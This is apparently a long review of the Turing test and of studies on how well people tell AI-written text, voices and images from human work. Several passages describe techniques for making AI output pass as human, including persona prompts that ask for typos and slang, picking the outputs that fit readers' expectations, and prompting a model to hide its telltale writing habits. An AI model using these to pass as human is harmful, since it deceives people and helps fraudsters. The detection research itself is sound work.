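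Searle's Chinese room argument goes further than Block's, because it applies to every program, including one that learns. A common reply is that the man in the room is only one part, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and symbols understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply respond that the program running in his head may understand what he does not.

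Turing had already answered a similar objection in 1950. He argued that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, the same is true of other people. People avoid this difficulty by adopting what he called a "polite convention" that everyone thinks, and he saw no good reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

Maudlin has a good response to this in his comment. When a stranger talks sensibly, part of our evidence that they think is our knowledge that they have a human brain like ours. He gives the example of a shopper who can recognise fruit at a glance, but who ought to look harder after hearing that people have been making convincing fakes. Developers train language models on human writing, so the models could sound thoughtful without having minds like ours. The same conversation is therefore weaker evidence of thought when it comes from a model, though it may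 still be some evidence.

More Turing tests will not settle whether a program that passes understands anything, because Searle's argument already assumes that the program's answers are perfect. Rapaport thinks that whether people take a model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. That is certainly true of misuse, since a scam victim loses the same amount of money whether or not the program understands anything.

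### A test of humanlikeness

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that the test is too narrow. He agreed that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but thought it would need specifically human intelligence. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls, and philosophers decide that something can fly if nobody can distinguish it from a seagull. Anything that passes their test can fly, but a helicopter would fail even though it flies.

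French suggested exposing a machine with questions about associations that people pick up without noticing, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. He expected a machine to get these wrong unless it had experienced the world as humans do. Turing had partly anticipated this complaint. He accepted that a machine might do badly because it thought very differently from a person, so he did not treat failure as a sign that a machine could not think. But he said this possibility need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well, which he treated as a sign of thinking.

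*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a much larger study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, bears on French's prediction. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. In the three language tasks, people and machines captioned a picture, gave a word that another word brought to mind, or held a conversation. In the three vision tasks, they named the main colour of an image, listed objects in it, or produced a pattern of eye movements across it. Judges then decided whether answers came from a human or a machine, in 72,191 trials.

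On word associations, judges recognised 47% of the machines' answers as machine-made, but said the same of 42% of the human answers. A program that learned only from text can apparently pick up human associations well enough to fool someone who sees them briefly. However, simple software trained on labelled answers told the two apart much better than people did. French wanted the judge to survey people beforehand and compare the witness's answers with theirs, which is closer to what the software does. He may still be right that associations can expose a machine if the judge has enough data.

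Zhang and colleagues also report almost no correlation between how well a system imitates people and how well it scores on ordinary measures of AI performance. For example, a captioning system called GIT scored higher for caption quality than one called BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing for human. In another of their examples, a dog is so well hidden in a picture that a person and a machine both mistake it for a wolf, so the machine imitates the person well even though its answer is wrong.

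Zhang and colleagues made this comparison only for captions and with just nine systems, too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. Even if the measured correlation were zero, the true one could be as high as about 0.66. The two performance scores, BLEU and CIDEr, grade a caption by its similarity to captions written by people, so they don't measure reasoning or general knowledge. The researchers say they are not trying to measure intelligence.

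Other results from the same study are better evidence that passing for human and being intelligent don't always go together. In the colour task, a simple formula for finding an image's main colour passed for human in 34% of its trials, though nobody would call it intelligent. In a live three-party game, judges identified GPT-3.5 Turbo as an AI every time. The researchers think its ease with technical terms from chemistry and physics and its habit of admitting to being an AI when it refused a question may have helped judges identify it.

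Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness directly and intelligence at most indirectly. In 1950, a lack of intelligence probably seemed most likely to give a machine away, so a test of humanlikeness was also a demanding test of intelligence. As machines have improved, other differences from humans have come to matter more.

Segersven and Henttonen treat the test more specifically, as a measure of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. They draw on two decades of sociological experiments in which outsiders try to pass as members of a group. An outsider succeeds when their fluency in the group's ways exceeds the members' skill at recognising outsiders. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Segersven and Henttonen think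 Searle and Block underestimate how much competence it takes to talk like an insider.

This reading explains why a model might pass in one community and fail in another. It also suggests that a fraudster posing as a colleague in the accounts department needs a model that sounds like someone who works there, and unusual intelligence might even arouse suspicion.

### Passing as evidence of general intelligence

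In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. By this they mean competence across many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. Like Turing, they say we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests.)

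They base this conclusion on more than the Turing test. In the University of California's account of the comment, Johnson explains that they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They judged that the best models had reached the lower two tiers by early 2026.

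Passing is therefore only a small part of their argument. The results in mathematics and science would be evidence of general intelligence even if no model had ever passed, but a talent for small talk would not establish it alone. Olympiad problems are also new each year, so they are a better check on whether a model is repeating stored answers. The Turing test adds a judge who can ask anything and follow up on the reply, which a fixed exam doesn't allow. Passing after an hour of questions like Turing's about the sonnet would be substantial evidence of intelligence, but four short replies to small talk provide very little.

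The comment has also drawn criticism unrelated to the Turing test results. Daniel Story, another reader who commented on Daily Nous, objects that the comment defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then calls it bias when critics mention tasks that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question more than the answer. A policy article in *Science* in August 2026 also seeks a different question. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), the article calls for an end to judging AI systems by whether they can imitate, match or replace a human.

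## How judges decide, and why their cues mislead them

As a measure of humanlikeness, the Turing test depends on what judges think humans are like. Jones and Bergen suggest that a witness wins by fitting the judge's idea of a human, or by not fitting the judge's idea of an AI. Judges look for cues such as typos, slang, jokes and gaps in knowledge. Many of the cues they trust don't help them tell humans from AIs, and some make them more likely to be wrong.

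### When a cue helps

A cue is evidence of a human only if humans show it more often than the machines the judge faces. The likelihood ratio measures this as the share of humans who show the cue divided by the share of those machines that do. The cue is evidence of a human if the ratio is above one, evidence of a machine if it is below one, and no evidence either way if it is exactly one.

Suppose that 30% of people make a typo in a short chat but only 10% of machines do. A typo is then three times as likely to come from a human as from a machine, so if the stranger was equally likely to be either, a typo raises the probability of a human from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that a persona prompt asks for typos and 40% of machines make one. The rate for people is still 30%, so the ratio falls from 3 to 0.75, and a typo lowers the probability of a human from 50% to 43%.

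The effect is larger in a three-party test. If a judge picks the witness who made a typo as the human when only one witness did, the same figures imply that the judge would be right 79% of the time against the first machines and 39% against the second. A careful judge can therefore do worse than guessing by following a rule that used to work. This may partly explain why judges who faced GPT-4.5 with a persona picked the human so rarely. Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that the models were winning because they made mistakes as a human would.

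### What judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked social or emotional questions in 50%. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and in 13% they tested whether the witness was aware of its situation, such as the weather or the look of the game's screen. Many judges used more than one approach in the same game.

The popular questions were not the most useful. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so such answers may be easy for them to imitate.

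Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a well-known trick for making a model ignore its instructions. These messages are unlike ordinary conversation, so they could push a model into an odd reply. But few judges tried them, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. To find out whether the messages themselves help, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen judges to use them. Even if the messages do help, a fraudster who knows about a trick can try to prepare the model for it.

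After each game, judges explained their verdict. They mentioned the witness's language style in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%, and many could offer only a gut feeling. Their verdicts were most accurate when they based them on how a witness handled questions or on what it did not know.

The result about handling questions needs some caution, because judges give their reasons after they have seen the witness. A reason they give mostly for ELIZA will look accurate even if it doesn't help them identify GPT-4.5. For example, one judge complained that a witness always asked a question back, which is what ELIZA does.

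### Why some judges took ELIZA for a human

The judges who took ELIZA for a human because of its rudeness had a sensible reason. ELIZA turns questions back on the person who asked them, which can come across as sarcastic.

Rudeness is a good sign of a human when the alternative is a polite chatbot like ChatGPT, but nobody trained ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to be polite. Judges used this cue on ELIZA with no way of knowing which kind of machine they faced.

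Judges made these mistakes because of their beliefs about AI, not because of the ELIZA effect. A bad chatbot can be mistaken for a human if its flaws are not ones judges expect from AI.

### Which cues worked in Finland

The Finnish test provides more detail because judges gave a verdict and a reason after every question as well as at the end. Segersven and Henttonen sorted these 178 verdicts by the evidence the judge had relied on. They then calculated a score by subtracting the number of wrong verdicts from the number of correct ones and dividing by the total, counting the least confident verdicts as undecided. The score runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives about 0.

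| What the judge went by | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language style, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | −0.35 |
| Personal life, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known or supposed limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half of the judges started with language style, the only basis on which they did significantly worse than chance. This was mainly because of colloquial Finnish, which 16 judges mentioned in a total of 23 verdicts, always as a sign of a human. Of those verdicts, two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided.

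Segersven and Henttonen illustrate the mistake with a judge who asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to worry so much about what people think. The judge ignored how specific the first witness's advice was and chose the second witness because that answer was missing a comma and used a colloquial Finnish verb form.

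The judges had some reason to trust language. In the earlier experiments with human outsiders, it was consistently the most accurate cue, because the outsiders made mistakes in the local way of speaking. ChatGPT 5.2 did not make the same kind of mistakes. It was also prompted to use everyday expressions and to avoid writing too formally or too perfectly, so it was imitating the cue that judges relied on most.

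The evidence for the cues that did better is weaker. The score for questions about personal life is barely significant, and the score for the limits of language models narrowly misses significance. Neither score is high. If judges had never been undecided, a score of 0.29 would mean that they were right about 65% of the time. The two researchers also initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the verdicts, and settled these by discussion. Still, judges in the United States also did best with messages aimed at how language models work, which makes the Finnish result more believable.

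Judges' confidence was not a reliable guide to which cues worked. Relying on cues about personal life was one of the better approaches, but judges who had done so at least once were less confident in their final verdict than those who had not.

### Shared rules that were wrong

People relied on misleading cues well before any model passed a controlled Turing test. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people in total read short self-descriptions and said which ones an AI had written. The human-written ones came from real profiles on the rental site Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance marketplace Guru. The others came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models that the researchers had trained further on such profiles. In the three main experiments, half of the profiles were AI-written,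 and readers were right 50% to 52% of the time.

Both models are long out of date, so this accuracy is weak evidence of how readers would do today, but the explanation for it has held up better. Readers agreed with one another slightly more than they would have by guessing, which means they shared some rules. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) summarizes the research as showing that people often get the answer wrong, but for reasons they agree on.

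To find these rules, Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made readers suspect an AI with the features that AI profiles really had:

| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | It was more common in |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI profiles |
| Repetition | AI | AI profiles |
| Grammatical problems | AI | Human profiles |
| Long words | AI | Human profiles |
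| Contractions, such as "I'm" | Human | AI profiles |
| "I" and other first-person words | Human | Neither |
| Mentions of family | Human | Neither |

Grammar provides a real example of a likelihood ratio. A separate group, asked only to label the profiles, found grammatical problems in 19.6% of the human-written profiles and 14.8% of the AI-written ones. The ratio is about 1.3, so a grammatical problem was weak evidence that a human wrote the profile, but readers in the main experiments tended to treat it as evidence of an AI.

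The profiles contained some clues to whether an AI had written them. The labellers found repetition in 12.7% of the AI profiles and 7.1% of the human ones. A simple rule that called a profile AI-written if at least a third of its labellers had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive was right only 58.8% of the time, but that was still more accurate than readers who were asked directly whether an AI had written the profile. The misleading cues those readers used seem to have cancelled out the useful ones.

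Jakesch and colleagues then showed that somebody could exploit these rules. They trained software to predict which profiles readers would take for human, and used it to select from the output of the same kinds of models. New readers judged the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that real people had written. Selecting the profiles that suited readers' expectations was enough to produce this result, without any improvement in the models' writing.

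### What later work confirms

Later research confirms that people share misleading rules, although the rules have changed. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones had 50 people read transcripts of two-party Turing tests. Readers took an informal tone as a sign of a human, and perfect grammar or formal language as a sign of an AI. One witness was GPT-4o, prompted to adopt a persona, write informally and make mistakes. Readers judged it human 84% of the time, significantly more often than they did real people. They were paying attention, since they recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time.

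In the earlier experiments, some readers thought a mistake showed a poor AI, and others thought it showed a fallible human. By 2025, readers seem to have noticed that chatbots write almost flawlessly and to have begun treating mistakes as a sign of a human. That rule is reasonable for a chatbot with no special instructions, but a sentence or two in a prompt can defeat it. The two studies used different texts and readers, so they cannot prove that opinion shifted, but a shift would fit what people have since learned from using chatbots.

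Asking their own questions did not help judges much either. Judges who played live were right 64% of the time and those who only read the transcripts 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. Rathi and colleagues suggest that judges may not have known which questions would be most revealing.

### Cues that developers can train into a model

Jones and Bergen's conversations did contain useful cues. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, analysed 557 pairs of them. They had GPT-5 rate each conversation for 32 traits and used a simple statistical formula to weight each trait. In a shortened version with 16 traits, brief replies, typos and lowercase writing pointed towards a human. Once the formula accounted for the other traits, slang, playful humour and follow-up questions pointed slightly towards a machine. The persona prompt asked for slang, so a model that follows instructions may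 use more of it than people do.

The full formula correctly classified 77% of the conversations, while the human judges were right in only 55% of the same games. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges because the formula learned from labelled conversations with the same machines, while the judges got no feedback. But it shows that the judges missed detectable differences.

This kind of cue may not stay useful for long. Hasan and colleagues used the score from their formula to train models to behave more like humans. When people compared pairs of chatbots, the trained version of one model won 62% of its comparisons and the original won 54%. Both were compared only with other chatbots, so these results do not show how the trained model would do against a real person.

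Jakesch and colleagues propose training models to write with a recognisable "AI accent". This would give readers a cue that was valid by design and that they could notice as easily as a speaker's regional accent. It could help with chatbots whose developers want to be honest. But a fraudster would use a model without the accent, and readers who had come to rely on the accent might trust that model more.

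### Does shared local knowledge help?

Judges also use cues other than style. Jones and Bergen's students picked the human in 61% of all their five-minute games, while the online workers did so in only 47%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have done better because of what they had in common with the human witnesses.

The transcript experiments offer some support for the idea that people may be better at recognising humans who talk as they do, even when they cannot ask them anything. Readers from the same student population as the people in the transcripts came within four percentage points of the live judges' accuracy. In an earlier version of the experiment, readers from a different population were 16 points less accurate than the live judges. However, these were two separate experiments, and they may have differed in other ways.

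Shared knowledge probably does not fully explain why students did better than online workers. Students did better with all but one of the approaches that Jones and Bergen identified, including many that need no knowledge of the campus. Their lead was largest when they asked about logic and mathematics or about current events, although shared knowledge should have helped most with questions about student life.

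The human witnesses also differed between the groups. The students averaged 21 years old and the online workers 39, but the persona in both groups was a young person who used slang. Student witnesses probably wrote much like the persona, while a 39-year-old who wrote in full sentences may have looked like the machine by comparison. The online workers could therefore have done worse even if they were equally good judges, because the humans they had to find were less like what they expected. Jones and Bergen's results cannot separate this explanation from the others.

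Shared background has not been enough in other experiments. It did not lift the Finnish judges above chance, and even friends of the imitated researcher sometimes chose the machine in the Personal Imitation Game. Segersven and Henttonen argue that judges need realistic expectations of AI as well as inside knowledge. A Finn fluent in colloquial Finnish can still choose wrongly if they believe that a model cannot write it.

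Whoever runs the model can also give it local knowledge. Jones and Bergen's prompts included the current psychology courses for the student games and the rate of pay for the games with online workers. They could also have included anything a university publishes on its website. A question about something nobody has written down, such as what two colleagues talked about over lunch, should be much harder to prepare for. But judges can ask such questions only of people they already know, so this doesn't help with a stranger on a dating site.

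## How well people spot finished AI text, voices and images

A judge in a Turing test can follow up a suspicious answer with another question. Most AI content reaches people as a finished item, such as a product review, a news article or a voicemail, and they have to judge it without being able to question it.

Being unable to ask questions may hinder detection less than one would expect. People who only read Rathi and colleagues' transcripts did almost as well as the judges who had held the conversations. Readers of a finished item can also take their time, and an article contains far more text than four short chat replies. But whoever publishes it can generate twenty versions and pick the most convincing, which is hard to do in a live chat.

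### Most people do little better than guessing

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. The material included restaurant reviews, student essays, medical exam questions and the personal statements of would-be spine surgeons. In 17 of the studies, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance, and in six they concluded that people could.

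The studies differed too much for Ramos to average their results, so he compared 34 estimates of accuracy with 50%. Eight were clearly above it, one was clearly below, and 25 were compatible with guessing. People did best with voices, where all three estimates were clearly above chance, and worst with text, where only two of 24 were. One of those two comes from a live conversation in which 21 women knew that their partner might be an AI. The other, the only clear success with finished text, comes from 576 Hungarian readers who correctly identified the author of short narratives 66% of the time.

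This count makes people look somewhat worse than they are. Ramos used the number of judges as the sample size, so somebody who judged a hundred texts counts as one observation. By that method, a study with 20 judges needs an accuracy of about 72% to count as better than chance, and a study with eight judges needs about 85%. Twelve of the 30 studies had 21 judges or fewer. In one of them, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course recognised AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the result counts as compatible with guessing because there were only two judges. The review is good evidence that the average person is a poor judge, especially since several of the larger studies also found accuracy near 50%, but it is much weaker evidence about whether some people are good judges.

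The most pessimistic result on text comes from *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), in which 1,054 people read fragments of news and rated them on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". On average, they rated text from six language models the same as text by human writers. Text from the smallest models, which can run on a home computer, passed for human as well as GPT-4o's did.

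The study is weaker than its size suggests. About 98% of the fragments came from machines. If the judgements followed the same proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned human writing, too few to reveal a small difference. The imbalance also means that people who suspected most texts would score well even if they couldn't tell the two kinds apart, which may be why people who said they were familiar with fake news scored higher. The published figures are also inconsistent. Loth and colleagues report that each person rated at least five fragments, which would give more than 5,000 judgements, over twice the number they say they collected.

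In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) ran a more balanced comparison, showing 203 people a Reddit post with two threads of comments. Real users had written one thread, and GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 had written every comment in the other. The researchers had told the models only to behave like Reddit users and had given them no personas. People picked the real thread in 61% of 1,205 comparisons. They were right more often when the other thread came from GPT-4o (66%) than when it came from Llama 3 (56%).

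Bouleimen and colleagues count this as a pass by Turing's 30% figure. But people answered 61% of 1,205 comparisons correctly, well above chance, so they did notice some difference between the threads.

The researchers then asked the 58 readers who scored at least 80% how they had done it. Most mentioned style, especially the lack of sarcasm and humour in the AI threads. However, each person made only about six comparisons. If all 203 had been equally skilled, with a 61% chance of being right each time, about 50 would have scored that high by luck. Researchers have to give each person many more texts to find out whether some people are really good at this.

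### Readers who are rarely wrong

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, asked five freelancers to each judge whether 300 articles were written by a person or a language model. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these, a language model wrote another article under the same headline. The freelancers saw one article at a time and received no training or feedback.

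The researchers found these readers partly by accident, after giving 60 articles to five people with varied backgrounds. Four never used language models or didn't use them for writing, and they did about as well as guessing. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and made almost no mistakes. The researchers then hired four more people with a similar background to the fifth, and all four did well too, which makes it less likely that the fifth person's result was a fluke.

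Among those 60 articles, the five frequent users correctly identified an average of 93% of the AI-written ones and mistook 3% of the human-written ones for AI. The other four recognised 57% of the AI articles but also mistook 52% of the human ones for AI. They were nearly as confident, averaging 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

Over all 300 articles, the five frequent users did as follows:

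| Reader | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 7% | 15 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 36 |
| 3 | 59% | 2% | 64 |
| 4 | 97% | 6% | 13 |
| 5 | 93% | 1% | 12 |
| Majority of the five | 99% | 0% | 1 |

The average reader was wrong about 28 of the 300 articles, or 9%, while the majority vote was wrong about one. Voting helps this much because the readers made different mistakes. If five people each misjudge 9% of articles independently, three or more of them will misjudge the same article about 0.6% of the time, or twice in 300. These readers looked for different things: one checked whether the quotations sounded natural, and another noticed the names. About two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude mentioned somebody called Emily or Sarah.

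When readers share the same wrong rule, as Jakesch and colleagues' readers did, a vote would only make their errors more consistent. Most people also read their messages alone, so the single-reader figures are a better guide to what an experienced person can do without help.

Such skill can fail quickly. Reader 3 caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets, where GPT-4o and Claude wrote them, but only 17% in the fourth, where OpenAI's newer o1-pro did. The rate fell because reader 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. In the fifth set, for which the researchers had told o1-pro to hide its writing habits, reader 3 caught none of the 30 AI articles. Reader 2 relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, and wrongly labeled 30% of the human articles as AI in the set that also contained Claude's articles.

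Some people are also good at spotting AI text in other languages. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people who study or build language models to judge nearly 9,000 examples in their native languages. The judges were right 87.6% of the time on average across nine languages, and almost perfect on Russian news, Chinese questions and answers, and English reviews of scientific papers.

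Wang and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, so they did not recruit ordinary readers. Many of their figures come from one person each, including the only English figure, which comes from a student. A deceiver could also remove some of the clues in seconds. The AI texts often had bullet points and formatting symbols, while the human texts were plain blocks, perhaps only because of how they were collected. Other clues were less superficial: human writers gave more exact names, dates and numbers, and their texts varied more in length and mood.

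### Why the results differ so much

Part of the disagreement comes from the task format. In all but two of Wang and colleagues' 21 tests, readers saw at least two texts together, so they could compare them, as in a three-party test. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which readers were more accurate with pairs than with single texts.

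Signal detection theory, the usual mathematical model of such decisions, gives a rough conversion between accuracy on single texts and accuracy on pairs of one human and one AI text. Suppose that each text gives the reader an impression of humanness, that these impressions follow a bell curve, and that human texts score *d* standard deviations higher than AI texts on average. An unbiased reader then judges single texts correctly with probability Φ(*d*/2) and pairs with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. A reader who judges 80% of single texts correctly would therefore judge 88% of pairs correctly.

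By this conversion, the 87.6% average would equal about 79% on single texts, and the 61% for Reddit threads about 58%. The difference in format therefore explains some, but not most, of the gap between studies. It can't explain the results of Russell and colleagues' readers, who judged articles one by one.

Those readers had up to 1,000 words per article to judge from, and length seems to matter most when there is very little text. The lowest accuracy in Wang and colleagues' study was 50.1%, from a reader who judged 900 single tweets in Arabic dialects. Among the tweets in Gulf Arabic, this reader identified only 29% of the AI tweets and mistook 19% of the human ones for AI. In the Reddit experiment, however, accuracy was highest for threads of eight comments and close to chance for threads of sixteen, perhaps because readers lost concentration, but the overall effect of length was not statistically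 significant.

Topic can matter more than length. People judging pairs of Vietnamese texts were right 80% of the time for news but only 51% for Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues think models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contains so much of it.

The model's instructions also affect how easily people spot its text. Wang and colleagues asked their readers to write new prompts that addressed the flaws they had noticed, such as by asking for specific details, no bullet points and more variety in length. The same readers then judged the new texts in 13 of the datasets, and their average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%. The new prompts fixed some flaws better than others. For instance, Arabic tweets became more personal but often ended with irrelevant hashtags.

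Russell and colleagues tried the same thing more aggressively. They paid their five readers for lists of the clues they used, turned the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone who followed it. The majority vote still caught all 30 articles. Individual readers caught 74% on average, compared with 93% on the first set, but nearly all of the drop came from reader 3. Good instructions can therefore get AI text past one reader's rules but still leave clues that a group might notice.

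Practice is the hardest of these explanations to test. Frequent chatbot use is apparently not enough, since it did not predict accuracy among Milička and colleagues' 254 participants and did not consistently predict it among Jones and Bergen's judges. Russell and colleagues' weak readers also included people who used language models for tasks other than writing. Their good readers used the models for work such as editing and copywriting, which requires close attention to how text is written. These readers may have done well because they knew how ChatGPT tends to write or because they already read more carefully than most people, and nine readers are too few to separate the two explanations.

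### Whether people can learn to do it

Milička and colleagues tested whether feedback helps people tell AI text from human text. Native Czech speakers each read 17 pairs of texts of about 100 words. Both texts in a pair continued the same passage, one written by the passage's human author and the other by GPT-4o. A randomly chosen group found out after every pair whether they had been right, while the others got their results only at the end. The group with feedback after every pair was right 65.1% of the time, and the other group 55.4%.

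The gap appeared during the session. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the group without feedback did not improve. If that rise was steady, a typical participant's chance of a correct answer would have gone from roughly 55% at the start to roughly 75% at the end.

Feedback seems to have weakened, but not removed, participants' mistaken assumption that a person had written the more readable text. Without feedback, their odds of being right were almost eight times as high when they found the human text easier to read as when they found the AI text easier. With feedback, the ratio was 3.4.

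Feedback also made people's confidence better match their accuracy. Without it, participants did worst when they chose the highest level of confidence, at which they were right less than half the time. This pattern largely disappeared in the feedback group, although average confidence was about the same in both groups. That benefit may matter more than a ten-point gain in accuracy, because a teacher who is wrongly certain that a student used ChatGPT may accuse the student instead of looking for other evidence.

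The experiment used one session and one model, so it does not show whether the skill lasts or carries over to other models. GPT-4o's text was also unusually easy to learn to recognize, because the researchers had set the model to choose the most probable next word every time, which encourages repetition. In their example, a mushroom expert begins one sentence after another with "I love".

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, used more varied texts, collecting 7,943 usable judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres. Accuracy was around 59% and improved by only 0.1% to 0.2%, which the researchers call practically negligible. This result resembles that of the Czech group without feedback, and suggests that exposure to AI text teaches people little by itself. The variety may also have made learning harder, since a pattern that identifies one model's news reports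 may not appear in another model's stories.

Short training courses have not done much better. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, a 2026 study of suspicion in book reviews, recounts earlier work in which training raised accuracy on GPT-3's writing to only about 55%. Milička and colleagues add that only one of the methods in that work, showing people examples, had a significant effect. The best results so far therefore come from people who get immediate corrections or regularly work with AI text, and few people who receive a suspicious message are in either position.

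### Spoken conversations and cloned voices

Language models' success in text has not carried over to speech. In *Human or Machine?*, 397 people listened to recorded conversations, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long, and judged whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. The nine systems included the spoken versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, but judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. No system passed, even though the researchers excluded conversations in which a system admitted to being an AI.

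Raters scored the systems close to humans for logic and for remembering what the other speaker had said, but much lower for rhythm, emphasis and emotion, and for too much flattery. When a speaker mentioned a plan to spend five days in Korea, a typical reply called it a "fantastic choice". Some of these faults come from the eager manner of a chatbot, which also helps people spot models in text when the models have no instructions to behave differently. The researchers collected these judgements by September 2025, so newer systems may do better.

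The same experiment included scripted conversations that software had read aloud, with background noise added. Listeners judged 64% of these correctly, compared with 84% of the conversations with live systems. A fraudster who leaves a voice message needs only scripted speech, so the 64% figure is more relevant to that threat.

A fraudster may also want to sound like somebody the victim knows. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested software that copies a particular person's voice. Listeners thought that the clone and the real voice belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that these are separate problems, since a voice can pass as human without passing as anyone in particular. For impersonation, the first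 result is more worrying, because a listener who believes they recognise their daughter may never ask whether the voice is human.

Listeners have done somewhat better in other experiments. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies put accuracy between 60% and 80%, but that it fell to 16% in one where only part of each recording was fake. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording that sounded artificial, and they did worse than chance on recordings that were entirely artificial. Yet the same people gave real and artificial speech different ratings for qualities such as how mechanical or expressive the voice was. They seem to have heard a difference without realising what it meant, much as Jones and Bergen's judges did with GPT-4.5.

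*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares a new experiment on voice recordings with one from 2021. People still recognised about as many fakes (71%, compared with 73% in 2021), but they mistook 36% of genuine recordings for fakes, up from 27%. The gap between these two rates, which measures how well people tell fake from real, therefore shrank from 46 percentage points to 35.

As fakes improved, people apparently kept catching as large a share of them only by becoming more suspicious of all recordings, including those of real people. The two experiments used different participants and recordings, so the comparison is not exact. In the newer experiment, people recognised only 61% to 66% of the fakes from commercial systems and from systems built like language models, compared with 75% to 77% for some older methods.

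Pooling judgements helps with voices as it does with articles. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), listeners' individual judgements scored 74% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, while the averaged judgements of the whole crowd scored 96%. Letting people hear examples of fakes first made almost no difference to either score. These fakes are several years old, though, and averaging only helps if listeners can still hear clues that a voice is fake.

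### Faces, pictures and video

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. A deepfake is AI-generated media that looks or sounds real, though the researchers also included text. Average accuracy was 55.5%:

| Type of content | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38% to 83% |
| Video | 57% | 48% to 67% |
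| Images | 53% | 42% to 65% |
| Text | 52% | 37% to 66% |

Every interval includes 50%, so none of these averages is significantly better than chance. The intervals are also wide enough to include fairly good performance. Their width comes more from large differences between studies than from a shortage of participants, and these differences also make the order of the four types uncertain.

In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 36 studies with 13,197 people and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, significantly above chance. Diel and colleagues' overall average was almost the same but not significantly above chance. People were also better at recognising real faces than fake ones, which suggests that they tend to assume a face is real.

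Attempts to help people detect fakes have had modest success. Accuracy rose to 65% in the experiments that Diel and colleagues analysed, though some of these gave people software help or exaggerated flaws in the fakes to make them easier to see. For faces, Stockner and colleagues found 62% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection. Somoray, Miller and Holmes describe the results as mixed in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*.

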